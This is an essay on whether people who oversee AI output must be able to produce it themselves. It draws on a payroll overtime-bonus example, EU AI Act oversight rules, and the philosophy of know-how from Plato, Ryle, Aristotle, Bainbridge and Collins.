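# Whether judging an AI's output requires the ability to produce it oneself

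## What an overseer does, and what "being able to do the work" means

AI systems now write programs, reports and contracts, and in most workplaces a person still decides whether to use the results. An overseer is the person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output and who is responsible for that decision. Overseers often approve work they could not have produced themselves. People have long asked whether critics, teachers and managers can judge such work well. For AI output, the answer affects who should approve it and whether overseers can fairly be blamed when it fails.

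Suppose an engineer at a company that pays its staff by the hour is reviewing an AI system's rewrite of the payroll program's overtime calculation. If she approves it, the change goes live on Friday. US law determines what the program should compute. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #56C* (2019), overtime depends on an employee's "regular rate", which is the week's pay divided by the hours worked, and a bonus that the employer promised in advance counts as part of that pay. In the department's example, an employee earns $10 an hour, works 43 hours and receives a $50 bonus promised for finishing a special order early. Wages of $430 plus the bonus make $480, which divided by 43 hours gives a regular rate of $11.16. For each of the three hours above 40, the employer owes an extra half of that rate, $5.58, so the overtime premium is $16.74.

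Now suppose the AI system's version works out the regular rate from the hourly wage alone. The premium comes to $15.00, and the employee loses $1.74. The program runs and gives the right sum for anyone without a bonus. This is an error of omission, meaning that something is missing from the output rather than wrong in it. Actual pay plans raise the same problem. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) considered a plan that used detailed criteria and formulas to reward drivers for punctuality, attendance and safety tasks. LeFave and Rho report in *DOL Opinion Letter Confirms Bonuses Under Predetermined Pay Plans Must Be Included* that the department concluded the employer could not leave those bonuses out of the overtime rate.

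Institutions put a person in this position partly because AI systems make mistakes and somebody has to catch them. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that after a run of outages Amazon now required a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Institutions also want a person who can certify the work and bear the consequences, which would be true even if the systems rarely erred. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a policy for contributors to the operating system's core, bars AI agents from signing off changes because only humans can legally certify where a contribution comes from. The human submitter reviews all the AI-generated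 code and takes full responsibility for it. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), a labour-economics paper that divides work into producing outputs and judging them, assumes that humans will still do some of the judging however capable AI becomes, because certification and liability can't be fully delegated. Philosophers add a tracing condition, which requires at least one person who understands enough to be answerable for what a system does.

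### Two skills and four tasks

Generative skill is the ability to produce a good output oneself. Evaluative skill is the ability to tell whether a given output is good, correct or fit for its purpose. The payroll engineer has generative skill if she could write an overtime calculation that pays everyone correctly, and evaluative skill if she can tell whether the one she is reviewing does.

*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a competency model for students who work with generative AI, describes judging as checking the output for factual and logical errors, missing edge cases, and unstated assumptions and risks, and deciding how far to rely on it. The payroll fault is a missing edge case that rests on the unstated assumption that pay is hours times wage. The model separates judging from framing (structuring the problem before the AI system generates anything) and steering (giving feedback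 that moves the output closer to an adequate solution). In a feasibility test, automatic graders scored the three separately. None of the three is the ability to write the output unaided, so the test does not show how judging relates to that ability.

An overseer's job also has several parts, some harder than others. The easiest is rejecting a bad output. The engineer can run the new program on the department's example, see $15.00 where the fact sheet has $16.74, and refuse approval without reading any code. Such a check takes far less work than producing the output and requires no skill at producing it. But it works here only if she thinks to test an employee with a bonus.

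Locating the fault takes more than noticing that the premium is wrong. The error could come from the rate, the count of hours, the half-time multiplier or the rounding. Omissions are harder to locate because there may be no faulty line, so she has to see where the missing step belongs.

To repair the fault, she has to know what the correct program would do, and a plausible repair can introduce a new mistake. In the fact sheet's second case, the same employee also receives an unannounced $25 on-the-spot bonus. That kind of bonus is excluded from the regular rate, so the premium is still $16.74. If an engineer in a hurry told the program to include every bonus, it would calculate a premium of about $17.61. She can describe the repair to the AI system instead of typing it herself, but a vague description could lead to the same error. The Linux kernel policy states that, with rare exceptions,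 an AI assistant that can find a bug can also fix it, but this isn't necessarily true of people.

Last, the overseer may have to take over. If the AI system keeps failing and payday is tomorrow, someone must write the calculation, which by definition requires generative skill.

Existing rules mostly concern the earlier tasks. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be in a position to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It does not require them to be able to produce the output. *Article 26* adds that organisations using such systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify what competence is necessary. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require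 more. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and maintainers may ask them to explain how the code works, but contributors do not have to show that they could have written it alone.

So whether an overseer needs to be able to do the work may depend on whether they are rejecting the output or repairing it. Taking over the work is the only case where they indisputably need that ability.

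### Four senses of "able to produce"

The meaning of "able to do the work" is unclear, and philosophers have debated it for decades, independently of AI. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his view as long the received one among philosophers. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against it in a 2001 paper, *Knowing How*. One of their examples is a master pianist who loses both arms in a car accident. They wrote that she still knows how to play the piano but has lost the ability to do so.

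Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, disputes that description. A person may be unable to play because she lacks the skill, or because she has the skill but lacks something she needs to use it, such as a piano. He argues that the pianist's loss of her arms is like the loss of a piano. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, reaches a similar conclusion using Alfred Mele's distinction between general and specific ability. A pastry chef who has run out of butter still has the general ability to make laminated dough and lacks only the specific ability to make it here and now. On this account, the pianist also keeps her general ability to play.

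Which side is right about the word hardly matters to the overseer. Both agree that the pianist cannot perform tonight and that she kept something important after the accident. An engineer who has broken her wrist, or who has no access to the payroll system's code until Monday, is in a similar position. She cannot write the change now, but nobody would think her a worse judge of it for that reason. An overseer has to be able to do the work now in order to take it over, but that requirement is far too strict for judging it.

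Stanley and Williamson also mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt that she cannot do herself. John Bengson and Marc Moffett later developed the example with an instructor named Pat, who has never been able to do the stunts he teaches, though his students win medals with them. Barker reports that when Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright put the case to 190 people, 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he cannot do them. Barker and Noë think the phrase "knows how" is misleading here. In their view, Pat knows how one does the stunts, which is knowledge about the stunts, and it doesn't follow that he knows how to do them. Barker argues that if Pat's knowledge counts as knowing how to do the stunts, then so does that of Albert, an unathletic scientist in Bengson and Moffett's paper who has studied the mechanics of skiing, and few people would want to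 say that Albert knows how to do them.

Pat's counterpart in payroll is a specialist who has taught overtime law for twenty years and cannot program. She can say what any correct payroll program must do. If that makes her "able to do the work", the requirement is to know about the work, and plenty of non-programmers meet it. If it does not, she is the test case for whether someone can judge a program without being able to write one. Her teaching doesn't settle whether she is able to do the work, since, as Ryle pointed out in 1946, a man may give good advice about behaviour without knowing how to behave.

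Some overseers could once do the work themselves. Barker separates the claim that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it now from the weaker claim that it requires having been able to do it at some time. The difference matters for a manager who wrote payroll code fifteen years ago in a language the company has since dropped. Noë thinks that time counts against the pianist as well. The longer ago her accident was, the less plausible it is that she still knows how to play, not least because the brain reorganises itself after an amputation. He adds that she may remain an expert judge of other people's playing. He offers no evidence that judgment outlasts skill in this way, and his argument does not depend on it, but many overseers may likewise have lost the skill and kept the judgment.

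Being able to do the work could also mean being able to do it given unlimited time. Bengson and Moffett describe Louis, a mathematician who knows a method for finding any digit of pi but could never reach a sufficiently distant one. Barker replies that Louis has the ability and can begin to exercise it, but will never finish. Almost any trained engineer could write the overtime calculation if she had months to study the law and the old code. If that counted as being able to do the work, the requirement would exclude almost no trained engineer, and meeting it would not help her decide by Friday.

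The definition also has to exclude luck. Barker borrows the example of a five-year-old who hits a bullseye once. The child was in a sense able to hit it, but not with control. Generative skill, in the useful sense, is therefore a general and reliable ability. The engineer has it if she would reliably write a correct overtime calculation under normal conditions and in roughly the usual time, even if she can't access the code today.

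### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that judging work requires the ability to produce it can mean three things. On a constitutive reading, the ability to produce is part of judging. To notice that the bonus is missing, the engineer has to work out what the program should do, which is already part of writing it. Noë gives this reading some support when he observes that a surfer looking at a calm horizon can perceive signs of the next wave that other people cannot. On a learning reading, people can learn to judge well, or keep that skill, only by producing work themselves. On an average reading, people who can produce the work judge it better on average than people who cannot, with exceptions in both directions.

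Someone can learn to judge work by producing it and later lose the ability to produce it. For example, a retired programmer who wrote payroll code for twenty years might no longer be able to get a calculation to run. Shown the AI system's change to the payroll code, she might still immediately ask what happened to the bonuses. If everyone who asks that question learned to ask it by writing such code, then the ability to judge the work can only be learned by producing it, but does not consist in being able to produce it now.

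The constitutive reading can also be true while the learning reading is false. Suppose that only someone who could have written the program can notice the missing bonus. A young engineer might still have picked up both abilities from reading the law and other people's code, without having written any payroll software. As Barker remarks, never having swum does not entail being unable to swim.

Suppose a payroll clerk who cannot program learns the bonus rule from the fact sheet and finds the missing $1.74 by working through one payslip by hand. Programmers may still catch more faults than clerks do on average, perhaps because they try cases that clerks never think of. The average reading would then be true, while the clerk looks like a counterexample to the other two. A defender of the constitutive reading can fairly reply that the clerk judged the payslip, which she can produce even though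 she can't write the program. Any claim about "the work" therefore has to specify whether the overseer is judging the program or the sums it produces.

The average reading can also be false while the learning reading is true. In an office where two juniors write all the code and the seniors who trained them can no longer write it, the seniors may well be the better judges of it, though they all learned to judge code by writing it.

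The readings also require different evidence and support different policies. A survey in which programmers find more faults than other people supports only the average reading, and an employer who accepts that reading might prefer programmers when hiring reviewers. One competent judge who has never been able to do the work is enough to refute the constitutive reading. If that reading is true, it is grounds for barring anyone who has never been able to do the work from approving anything. Researchers have to follow people over time to test the learning reading, and an employer who believes it has a reason to keep trainees writing code that an AI system could write faster.

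One view is that an overseer must be able to do the work, because recognising a good output draws on the same ability as producing one. Another is that judging is a separate ability, which people can have without being able to produce the work themselves. A third is that people learn and maintain judgment by doing the work, so a single overseer might manage for years on old practice, but a profession that had stopped practising could not. The last two views are compatible, since judging could be a separate ability that people happen to get through practice. They differ on whether study, conversation and reviewing other people's work could replace that practice.

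## The view that a judge must be able to do the work

The idea that only a practitioner can judge a practitioner is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The dialogue is about temperance, a virtue that the speakers take to include self-knowledge. Critias, one of the speakers, defines it as a "science of science", meaning knowledge only of what knowledge is and who lacks it. He and Socrates had hoped that a ruler with this knowledge could see who knew what, give each task to the right person, and so run the city without error. Many companies would like a manager who could do the same with their AI systems.

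Socrates replies that with the science of science, a person can know at most that a doctor has some kind of knowledge. To find out whether it is medical knowledge, the examiner has to look at health and disease, the subject of medicine, and ask whether the doctor's statements about particular cases are true and whether the treatment is right. Nobody can answer those questions without knowing medicine, so only a doctor can examine a doctor. Critias's temperate man will miss the impostor, in medicine and everywhere else, because a person can recognise only a "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

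Plato may not have believed this himself. Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit (169c3–175a8)*, reads the passage as a reductio, in which Socrates adopts Critias's definition to show that it leads to no useful result. She calls the argument dialectical and therefore inconclusive. She also warns that Plato need not endorse the distinction it relies on, between knowing that someone has knowledge and knowing what the knowledge is. Socrates ends by calling the inquiry worthless and complaining that he and Critias granted things they should not have. But both concessions he names favoured Critias, and neither is the step about the doctor.

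The argument works well against the idea of a general talent for judging. A reviewer who knows everything about approval procedures but nothing about overtime cannot tell that $15.00 is the wrong premium. The argument works less well as a case that judges must be able to do the job. Socrates moves from "needs the medical art" to "has to be a doctor", but the two are the same only if everyone who knows medicine can also practise it. The Greek word *techne* covers both a body of knowledge and a craft, which makes this step easy to take. The passage does not address someone who has the knowledge without the craft, such as the overtime-law teacher who cannot program.

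Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, starts from the same passage and asks whether a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Perhaps novices can check experts in a similar way, but such checks only measure how reliable the source is. An engineer who knows that an AI system gets 99 changes in 100 right still doesn't know whether a particular change is right.

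### Ryle on spectators and players

Plato's argument depends on a link between understanding a craft and being able to practise it, which Ryle (1949) tries to provide in *The Concept of Mind*. He argues against the theory that we understand other people's actions by inferring hidden events in their minds, and begins with two people watching a game of chess. Both see every move, but only the one who knows the game can appreciate how clever or stupid the players are.

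Ryle then argues that the second spectator simply lacks knowledge of chess. He rules out a method for inferring the players' private thoughts from their moves. A person can look inside a railway signal box and learn which lever works which signal, but on the theory he is attacking, nobody can look inside another mind to learn which thoughts go with which moves. He also rules out psychological theory, because a boy who has studied a little geometry can follow a good deal of Euclid without any.

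Ryle's next premise is that players and spectators apply the same standards. The rules a player follows also govern the spectator's applause and jeers, and both watch for mistakes. Ryle infers that performing and understanding are "merely different exercises of knowledge of the tricks of the same trade". Someone who knows how to tie a clove-hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, to correct a pupil, and to work out what went wrong in a bad knot. He concludes that the judge of a performance needs "some degree of competence in performances of that kind", and that a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew.

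The clove-hitch example shows that people who can tie the knot can also judge it. The view requires the converse, that people who can judge the knot can also tie it, and shared standards don't establish that. A high jumper and the official beside the bar agree on what counts as clearing it, though only the jumper can do it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the chess spectator, and chess is a convenient choice because anyone who knows the rules well enough to follow a game can already play one, if only badly. In the overtime-pay example, by contrast, a payroll clerk can learn the bonus rule in an afternoon and be no closer to writing a program.

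Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a judge needs a little of the ability to do the work. Ryle adds that appreciating a performance does not take the same degree of competence as carrying it out, and that a good dramatic critic may be a mediocre actor or playwright. He points out that there would be no teachers or pupils if following an operation required complete ability to perform it. He also separates judging from explaining. A well-trained sailor boy can tell whether someone else's knot is right but may be unable to describe in words how to tie it. An overseer in the same position could reject a bad output but would struggle to tell the AI system how to repair it.

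### Bainbridge on checking a better decision-maker

Ryle says an ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's tactics. Many people who oversee AI systems are now in that position, because the system does the task better than they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem long before modern AI, in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process. A human operator watched for faults, and had to call a supervisor or take over when something went wrong.

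Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that the operator of a plant must check that its computer is doing the job well, even though the computer was installed because it does that job better than the operator. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster than a person can, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgment was inadequate for these decisions, it is hard to see how human judgment could pick out the acceptable ones, so Bainbridge concludes that the operator has "an impossible task".

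The monitor could check the computer's decision by working it out herself and comparing the two. When the answers differ, though, the computer's is more likely to be right, since the plant uses a computer because it makes these decisions better than people do. Making every decision twice also takes more work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. The monitor could instead judge the decision by its results, but that doesn't help if the first sign of a bad decision is an accident.

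A judge could also get the standard from somewhere else, as the payroll engineer does when she runs the program on the Labor Department's example. In a plant, a display can show the operator what values the process should have at each moment. Bainbridge thinks this only moves the problem, because a computer that can generate the right values could also do the monitoring, and then somebody has to check that computer. This objection is weaker against the department's example, which people worked out independently of any AI system.

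So the argument is strongest when decisions are fast and no independent answer exists. It also depends on "better" meaning better in every case. An AI system could almost always write cleaner code than the engineer and still leave out the bonus, and she could notice the omission. "Impossible" seems too strong for work like hers, where she has until Friday and trying the right example can make an error obvious.

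Bainbridge's support also creates a problem for the view that a judge must be able to do the work. Many of her operators had run their plants by hand. If even they cannot judge a computer that runs the plant better, then being able to do the work is not enough, and a judge would have to match the system being judged. That standard is far higher than Ryle's "some degree of competence", and fewer people will meet it as AI systems improve. One of her suggestions is that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, it should use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient.

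Her second argument is that skills and knowledge fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be an inexperienced one by the time she has to take over.

### Engineers who hold the view now

Software engineers have raised similar worries about their own work. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried much more about becoming unable to use AI safely for important work than about losing the ability to write code alone.

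A security engineer at the company said Claude had once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest, and that only someone with experience and judgment would have seen the problem. This is good evidence that beginners miss some faults, but weaker evidence that spotting them requires being able to write the code. Experienced engineers have usually both written and reviewed a lot of code, and we can't tell from the anecdote which helped. Some colleagues were unworried, including one who said their engineering skills were certainly atrophying, but that they no longer needed those skills and could get them back.

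The software researcher Diomidis Spinellis goes further. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Programmers who try to write a non-trivial change themselves without understanding the code fail and find out. A reviewer whose AI-generated change has already passed the automatic tests gets no such warning, and may approve it in the mistaken belief that she understands it. Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, according to which the least competent people are especially prone to overrate themselves, but he offers no measurements of code reviewers.

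Ryle thinks a judge relies on competence at the task itself, whereas Spinellis thinks the judge relies on understanding, and that programmers discover whether they have it by writing the code. If Spinellis is right, another test of understanding might work just as well. For example, a reviewer could predict what the program will do with an unusual payslip, then run it to check.

An engineer at a large technology company states this view most frankly, in *Stack Underflow* (The New Atlantis, summer 2026). The engineer asks how to manage work while forgetting how to do it, and argues that managers are largely limited by their own technical expertise. Part of the evidence is a coding test that the engineer gave up on. Despite more than ten years of programming, the engineer could not build a tree, a basic data structure, in Java.

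But the author could still describe the solution, and even teach it. They knew how such a program should work, though they could no longer write one. The author does not report trying to spot a mistake in someone else's tree. If they could have spotted one, they are a better judge than they fear, at least of faults in the design. Faults in the details of the Java might have been harder for them to catch.

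### Critics who cannot paint

The obvious objection is that many critics can't do what they criticise. Art critics don't have to show that they can paint before they review a painting. Ryle himself mentions literary critics who set out excellent rules of prose style in terrible prose.

His defenders can answer that know-how comes in degrees. People can partly know how to play chess, whereas they either know that Sussex is an English county or they don't. The bad stylist can still write, and the indifferent playwright can write a play. A critic who has never finished a painting may still know how to mix a colour or sketch a figure, and may be able to say what would happen to the picture if the window were on the other side. Ryle says that a commentator who appreciates Plato's arguments knows how to do part of what Plato knew how to do, and on this reply the art critic likewise knows how to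 do part of what the painter does.

The reply can easily become empty. Ryle counts criticising a knot, and imagining the correct way to tie it, as exercises of knowing how to tie it. If those are enough to show know-how, then every good critic has it by definition, and a critic who can't paint could never be a counterexample. "A judge needs some competence" would then mean only that a judge needs to be able to judge. To avoid this, the defender has to require some ability to produce. But if any amount will do, the requirement excludes only complete beginners, and a programmer who once wrote a calculator at school would qualify to approve the payroll change.

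An intermediate version of the view does matter. It holds that to find a fault, a judge must be able to do the part of the work where the fault lies, at least slowly and clumsily. The payroll clerk who can work out a regular rate by hand meets this requirement for the missing bonus, but not for a fault in how the program reads its database. An engineer who knows databases but has never heard of the regular rate meets it only for the database fault. An employer who accepted this version would stop looking for one person who could write the whole program, and would instead make sure that the reviewers together could do every part of it.

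The requirement is stricter for errors of omission. The AI system's program multiplies hours by the hourly wage, which is also how the correct calculation begins. Ryle observes that the first ten motions in tying two different knots may be identical, so a knowledgeable onlooker who decides too early can mistake one knot for the other. An engineer might be able to write every line in front of her and still approve the change, because she doesn't know about the missing step and sees nothing that would make her look for it. She needs to be competent in the part that is missing, and she can't find out which part that is by reading the output.

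If a judge needs only partial know-how, the view is too weak to justify a rule that only people who could have written a program may approve it. This weaker view could still turn out to be false, if some critic reliably found faults in a part of the work that she could not do even badly.

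## The view that judging is a separate ability

Aristotle tried to rebut the argument that only a doctor can examine a doctor. In Book III of the *Politics*, which Classical Wisdom reproduces in English, he asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account, or whether officials, like doctors, should answer only to their peers.

Aristotle's answer relies partly on a kind of person whom Socrates leaves out of the *Charmides*. Besides ordinary doctors and superior ones, there are intelligent people who have studied medicine, and Aristotle says that we credit them with the power to judge as much as we do the professionals. The overtime-law teacher who cannot program is such a person, at least for the legal half of the payroll change. But people's trust in such judges doesn't show that they judge well.

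Aristotle also thinks that many ordinary judges can do better together than a few good ones, because different people understand different parts of a poem or a piece of music. He isn't sure that this holds for every crowd. A lawyer, a clerk and a programmer could divide the payroll change between them in this way, but somebody has to fit the parts together. *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018) discusses Elijah Millgram's claim that specialised fields have become incomprehensible to one another. Millgram argues that practical arguments now draw on many of these fields, so nobody can assess a whole argument, and mistakes build up. The bonus could be left out in this way if the lawyer reads "regular rate" in the program's description and assumes it has its legal meaning, the programmer assumes it means the hourly wage, and each approves the part they understand.

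### The user and the maker

Aristotle's most direct reply is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

Samuel Johnson used a similar example in June 1763, in a conversation recorded in Boswell's *Life of Johnson*. Boswell and two friends had published a pamphlet attacking David Mallet's tragedy *Elvira*. One of the friends, Dempster, later felt that they hardly had the right to criticize it, since any of them would have been proud to write a play half as good. Johnson disagreed: "You may abuse a tragedy, though you cannot write one." He added that a customer may scold a carpenter for a bad table without being able to make one, because making tables is not the customer's trade.

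Dempster was sure the play was bad but doubted that he was entitled to say so. Johnson's reply settles whether he was entitled, but it doesn't show that critics who can't write plays judge them accurately. His example of the table suggests why they might, since a customer who eats at a table every day will soon know if it wobbles.

The first argument for a separate ability is that a product's user knows its purpose better than its maker does. This argument applies especially well to errors of omission. A pilot knows what a rudder has to withstand, while a carpenter who has never been to sea may leave out something that only matters in a storm. A payroll clerk who answers questions about bonuses every December may first check that a new payroll calculation includes them.

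But users mostly learn about quality by using the thing. The guest judges the feast after the cook has finished, while the payroll engineer has to decide before anyone is paid. Some faults also stay hidden in use. A householder notices a leaking roof but not a beam that is slightly too thin. The employee, the final user of the payslip, could lose $1.74 a week for years without noticing. Aristotle claims only that outsiders can judge the products of "some arts".

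### The ear and the hand

The second argument is that perceiving quality is a different capacity from creating it, regardless of what the judge knows about the purpose. In Cicero's *De Oratore Book 3*, the orator Crassus makes this argument to explain why uneducated listeners respond to the rhythm of a speech. He says that few people in a theatre understand metre, yet the whole audience cries out if an actor makes a syllable too short or too long. Crowds also drive musicians off the stage for playing out of tune. Crassus marvels that the educated and the uneducated differ so little in judging when they differ so widely in performing.

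Crassus explains this by a tacit sense that everyone has by nature. That explanation works for rhythm and pitch, but he concedes that people have less natural ability to judge pictures and statues, and presumably they have none for overtime law. He also says that art achieves nothing unless it moves and delights people. If so, the crowd's reaction is part of what makes a speech good, and the crowd can hardly be mistaken about it. Readers can be mistaken about a payroll program, however, because it can please all of them and still underpay the staff.

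In *Critique of Judgement*, Kant writes that judging beautiful things requires taste, while producing beautiful art requires genius. He calls taste "merely a judging and not a productive faculty", and says that a would-be work of art can show either one without the other. Artists also need taste to check their own work, he adds, and they reach a satisfactory form only after many laborious attempts.

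This last point gives those who think judging is a separate ability a good answer to Ryle. Makers may judge well because making good things requires judging them along the way. If so, people need judgment to make things well, but they can have it without being able to make anything. Practitioners might then be better judges on average, but a critic who had trained her taste on many examples could still match them.

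Kant's argument does not easily apply to payroll programs, though. He separates judging from producing because genius cannot be taught. In his view, Homer could not have explained how his ideas came together, whereas Newton could lay out every step of his reasoning for others to learn. Kant concludes that in science the greatest discoverer differs from a hard-working pupil only in degree. Writing a payroll program is like Newton's work in this respect, since people do it by rules they can learn. Kant also holds that judging a work of art, unlike judging a flower, requires a concept of what the thing is supposed to be, so taste alone is not enough even in art. For rule-governed work, computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, may offer a better reason to separate judging from producing, because some answers are much easier to check than to find.

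### Learning a field by talking

Even a perceptive critic has to learn what good work in a technical field looks like. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that she can learn this entirely by talking with practitioners. They call the resulting fluency in the field's language and judgments interactional expertise, and contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

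Collins and Evans argue that a group could not develop a language for chairs if none of its members could sit down, but that an individual who cannot sit can learn what a chair is from people who can. One of their examples is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but, by his account, completely fluent in speech. They admit that Sacks was writing for another purpose and is not a reliable source on this. They conclude that talk alone can't teach anyone to practise, but can give someone an understanding as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. They think peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on this kind of understanding all the time.

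Harry Collins used himself as his main test case. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent cosmic events. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of what he had learned. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers without names and had to say which came from Collins. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

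The organisers made the test easier for him in some ways by banning mathematical questions, editing the answers to remove signs of style, and having the judges concentrate on substance. More importantly, he had to produce answers, and nobody asked him to find the fault in a result.

A second test in 2015 came closer to that, because Collins also marked other people's answers. Nine people, including Collins, answered eight questions. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals.

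| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

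The first column repeats the earlier result, with Collins close to the specialists and everyone else far behind. The last column is better evidence about judging. Collins marked the specialists ten points above the astronomers, a slightly larger gap than the specialists found. The two social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone about the same mark. The social scientists who knew Collins's work put the groups in the right order, although the physicists rated answers from people like them poorly. They may have recognised good answers that they could not have given, or just recognised how a specialist sounds.

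Being able to do physics in general did not help much. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, and one gave marks that were close to random. The other rated the specialists well above everyone else, Collins included. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that style played a part.

Collins also wrongly thought the specialists had made a mistake on one question, which asked why a future detector should go underground. Part of the reason is that small changes in gravity near the mirrors disturb the measurement. Collins believed that these changes came mostly from moving air, which a shallow tunnel would avoid. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more, which calls for a much deeper site. An overseer in his position would have rejected correct work. Collins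 concludes that interactional expertise decays without constant contact with the people who do the work.

### Could he have found an error?

The best evidence that Collins could do this comes from an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, which he and Evans reproduce. Barish directed LIGO, the American project building detectors with arms four kilometres long. He told Collins that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced the noise to the required level, so the longer arms would give the detectors the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the large detectors would need. It had not, so Collins asked whether some noise could depend on power recycling and therefore be missing from the prototype's results. Barish agreed that it could, although he called it technical noise, which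 is tedious to remove but not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins noticed a gap in an expert's argument about a machine that Collins himself could not have helped to build. This makes him close to the critic who would refute even the weak version of Ryle's view. But this is only one example, and he had help. He was arguing the position of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he told Barish that the project's previous director had seen new noise appear whenever the arrangement changed. Collins may have been repeating a practitioner's objection at the right moment, though that would still be a useful skill for an overseer.

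Collins did worse with calculations. He once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to another heated dispute with the physicists, and Collins and Evans now call the attempt futile. So passing as an expert in conversation shows that someone can ask what a result depends on, and perhaps notice that the answer is unsatisfactory, but not that they can find a mistake in the result itself. A manager who has spent ten years among payroll programmers might well ask whether a new calculation includes bonuses, and get the omission fixed. She is less likely to notice that the program rounds the hourly rate before multiplying it. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error. People who judge sports they never played would also make a good comparison.

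### Judging the source

Practitioners don't always examine the output either. In 1996 Joe Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins, who had read the paper, asked physicists what they thought of it and found that none of them had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that they ignored it, even though an outsider would have seen nothing wrong with it. In 2015 the paper still passed the automatic screening that a large physics archive applies to new submissions.

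Outsiders often can judge only the source. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, and Goldman wrote his 2001 paper partly to show that it needn't be. He considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. One is their arguments, since a novice may be able to see that one expert answers objections and the other evades them. The other four are how many other experts agree with each, credentials and other appraisals by people qualified to assess experts, each expert's interests and biases, and their track records.

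Some of this applies poorly to AI systems. An AI system can defend a wrong calculation as fluently as a right one, so arguing well is weak evidence that it is right. Agreement is also hard to interpret. Goldman argues that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this is not true in general, because a follower who chose her guru carefully provides some evidence that the guru is reliable. But ten copies of the same AI model did not choose one another, and if one leaves out the bonus, the others may well approve the omission. Interests are a problem too, because the company that sells the system often supplies the evidence that it works.

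Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A record is useful when outsiders can eventually check the expert's claims. Someone who knows no astronomy can't tell beforehand whether an astronomer has predicted an eclipse correctly, but she can see whether it happens on the predicted day. If the astronomer has been right many times, the novice has good reason to believe the next prediction, even though she couldn't make it herself.

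Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to evaluate its experts. This happens when outsiders have no test of expertise in the field, such as whether an eclipse occurs as predicted, and the field has no link to another one where they do have a test. His candidates include morality and aesthetics. He doesn't think outsiders are helpless in these fields, but a person with poor judgment can pick bad experts, learn from them, and become more confident in the judgment that led her to pick them. This is awkward for Cicero and Kant, whose examples come from the arts, because people without training may find it easiest to form a judgment there but have the least chance of discovering that it is poor.

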